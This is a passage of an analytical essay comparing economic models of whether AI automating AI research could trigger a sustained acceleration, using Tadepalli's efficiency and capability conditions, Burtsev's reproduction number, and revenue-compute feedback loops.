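Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, objects to combining all research into one quantity. He writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. Efficiency here refers to running models, not training them.

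In his model both have to improve fast enough. If AI gets cheaper but takes over no new tasks, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If AI takes over new tasks without getting cheaper, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more work. Measuring growth in logarithms, he states two conditions:

growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

growth of the ceiling set by human tasks / growth of research effort > 1

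The ceiling is the most research possible with unlimited compute for running AI. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which grows about 2.4-fold a year, and estimates that the efficiency of running models grows about 2.5-fold. The ratio of the logarithms, 0.92/0.86, is 1.07, so efficiency barely meets its condition.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli attributes 46% of the recent growth in METR's time horizon to software, which amounts to a 2.4-fold rise each year. He uses the time that people took on METR's test tasks to gauge how much research work consists of long tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. At that rate the human share shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 each year, for example from 50% of the work to 16%. With an elasticity of substitution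 σ of 0.61 between tasks, the ceiling rises about 19-fold a year, so it doubles 3.45 times as often as research effort does.

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence:

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli says this share is not the probability of an acceleration. The draws reflect the spread of existing estimates, which come from a period when AI did little of the research. Changing the ranges would change the percentage.

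A firmer result is that the efficiency condition is usually the harder one to meet. Efficiency has the lower ratio in 80% of draws and is the only obstacle in 37%. Knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An acceleration never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happens in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

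Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency growth combines four sources. Half the weight goes to a study of falling prices for openly available models, which implies 3.2-fold growth a year at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The other half is split equally between estimates for pre-training (2.7-fold), image recognition (2.5-fold) and the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale (1.1-fold). Leaving out the last estimate and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the ratio from 1.07 to 1.26. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort would lower it to 0.80. Each choice is defensible, but they lead to opposite answers about whether automated research could outrun diminishing returns.

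The capability ratio has more room for error, but it is based on little data about long tasks. Tadepalli fitted his curve to the 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting it to tasks over one hour instead would cut the ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring. If the last research tasks to be automated are those that are hard to grade rather than long, a longer time horizon may be little help in predicting when AI will take them over.

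The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments and training. Tadepalli describes it as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, so a laboratory could meet both conditions and still have to wait for experiments. The model can also understate the potential for acceleration. It rules out an acceleration that starts from superhuman judgement, because it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient at tasks it already does.

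### When an acceleration would show

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that measures how much further improvement each improvement produces. This number is the extra research productivity that reaches the next generation of models, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Gains grow from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Since the gains can start small, passing this threshold might not look like much at first.

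Burtsev's model includes the time it takes for an improvement to reach a finished AI model that researchers can use. This delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits the speed, because a gain can't grow by more than a factor of the reproduction number in each development cycle, however productive the research. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a gain would take almost two years to double. During that time, an acceleration would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Fast progress is also weak evidence that the threshold has been passed, because a developer can speed up research by buying more chips without strengthening the feedback loop.

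Eth and Davidson expect the cycle to get shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish its training runs three times as fast and use the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. They also expect developers to rely more on improvements that need no new training run, such as better software around a finished model. Both responses are plausible, but faster training would not by itself shorten safety tests or human review.

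Several laboratories could also pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Together they reach 1.1. A measurement inside one company would miss this effect, but the effect is weaker when rivals keep their methods secret. Burtsev presents these results as properties of a model, not as forecasts.

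### Acceleration on tasks that are easy to check

The loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, which is a narrower skill than being useful in general. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to start with tasks that a computer can grade, including writing software, doing mathematics and tuning algorithms. Breakthroughs might become frequent in those fields while progress stayed slow in work with less certain goals.

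Whether progress in broad abilities also accelerates depends on how much each improvement in efficiency adds to them. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency makes algorithmic progress 15% faster but adds 19% less to broad abilities than the doubling before it, perhaps because nobody has the data to teach them. Progress in broad abilities would then slow by about 7% with each doubling, even as the laboratory's algorithmic progress sped up.

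A narrow acceleration could also run out by itself if AI can improve only one of two necessary parts of training. If each part initially takes half the compute, a 1% gain in one makes training 0.5% more efficient overall. Once that part has become ten times as efficient, another 1% gain adds only 0.09%. The feedback loop is then less than a fifth as strong as it was, and it recovers only if AI learns to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. The experiments with agents are reasonably consistent with this, since the agents did best when they had a score to raise and worst when they had to decide which approach to abandon.

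This is also a reason to be careful with any calibration that uses the ECI. An agent that gains a point on benchmarks may get better at tuning a training program but improve much less at choosing a research direction. However, narrow and broad skills may not stay separate. A system that only searches for better algorithms might find one that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

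### Revenue that buys more compute

The models so far keep the number of chips fixed, but developers use their revenue to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop using a framework from a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for compute and data that make AI more capable again. Some of the compute goes into larger training runs and some into research. The strengths of the loops add together, so their total can exceed 1 even when the algorithmic loop alone does not.

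If the algorithmic loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Suppose compute makes up two thirds of research effort and chip purchases rise in line with revenue. With Cunningham and colleagues' other values, and leaving out data, each ECI point would then need to raise revenue by about 4%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year, so revenue has grown by more than 7% per point.

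That comparison probably makes the economic loop look stronger than it is. Revenue grew partly because customers adopted existing models, and Cunningham and colleagues note that investors pay for most of the developers' spending. If the combined strength of all the loops were well above 1, the ECI would probably have begun to curve upwards, but it has risen steadily since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this version of their condition.

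The economic loop is also slower than the algorithmic one, because a new data centre needs land, power and chips, while a better algorithm can be used in the next experiment. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition. The economic loop also depends on models having broad abilities, since customers don't pay for a model's skill at tuning its own training program. AI's effect on the economy as a whole has been small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

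### Where the models part ways

Tadepalli seems to disagree with Cunningham and colleagues about whether a sustained acceleration requires AI that needs less compute to run. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, such AI helps but isn't necessary, because smarter AI can sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, while in Tadepalli's model nothing can substitute for it. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. When a model writes better code with the same compute, Cunningham and colleagues count a gain in capability, and Tadepalli counts a gain in efficiency. The remaining disagreement is about new tasks, because Tadepalli assumes that AI gains little from taking over another task without extra compute for it.

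Eth and Davidson start from full automation, while in Tadepalli's model a few tasks always remain for people. His model is more useful for the years before full automation, when researchers can watch the human share shrink, and he says it is unsuited to the period after. If AI took over the last human task, the ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, which is close to Eth and Davidson's requirement that r exceed 1.

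Compute for experiments matters more than either of these differences. The strength of the algorithmic loop is r multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort that follows a 1% gain in efficiency. The table below calculates it with research effort tripling each year:

| How AI contributes to research | Increase in effort | Strength if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Strength if it grows 10-fold |
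|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research, and experiments never hold it back | 1% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| AI does all the research, but fixed experimental compute has two thirds of the weight | 0.33% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| AI has quadrupled all research effort over 16 ECI points | 0.56% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| AI has quadrupled only labour, which has a third of the weight | 0.19% | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The loop's strength stays below 1 in both rows that give experiments a large weight, even when efficiency grows tenfold. These rows assume a σ of 1, and a lower value would weaken the loop further as AI labour became abundant. However, better algorithms could also make experiments cheaper, which would move full automation back towards the top row. The full-automation rows count only the number of AI researchers, not their quality. If efficiency gains also made each of them smarter, and this doubled their effect,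 as Davidson and Houlden estimate, the strength in the second row would rise to 0.67 and 1.4.

All the calculations in the table assume that the response stays constant under conditions nobody has observed. If the apple-picking model is right, a better AI model brings a burst of extra research that then fades, so a survey taken shortly after a release would overstate the lasting gain in effort per ECI point.

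A laboratory could measure this term directly with a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. For instance, a developer could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, keep their compute the same, and compare how much each group had improved its algorithms several months later. The comparison would have to cover the whole research process, not just writing code, because a survey of programmers' productivity leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments.
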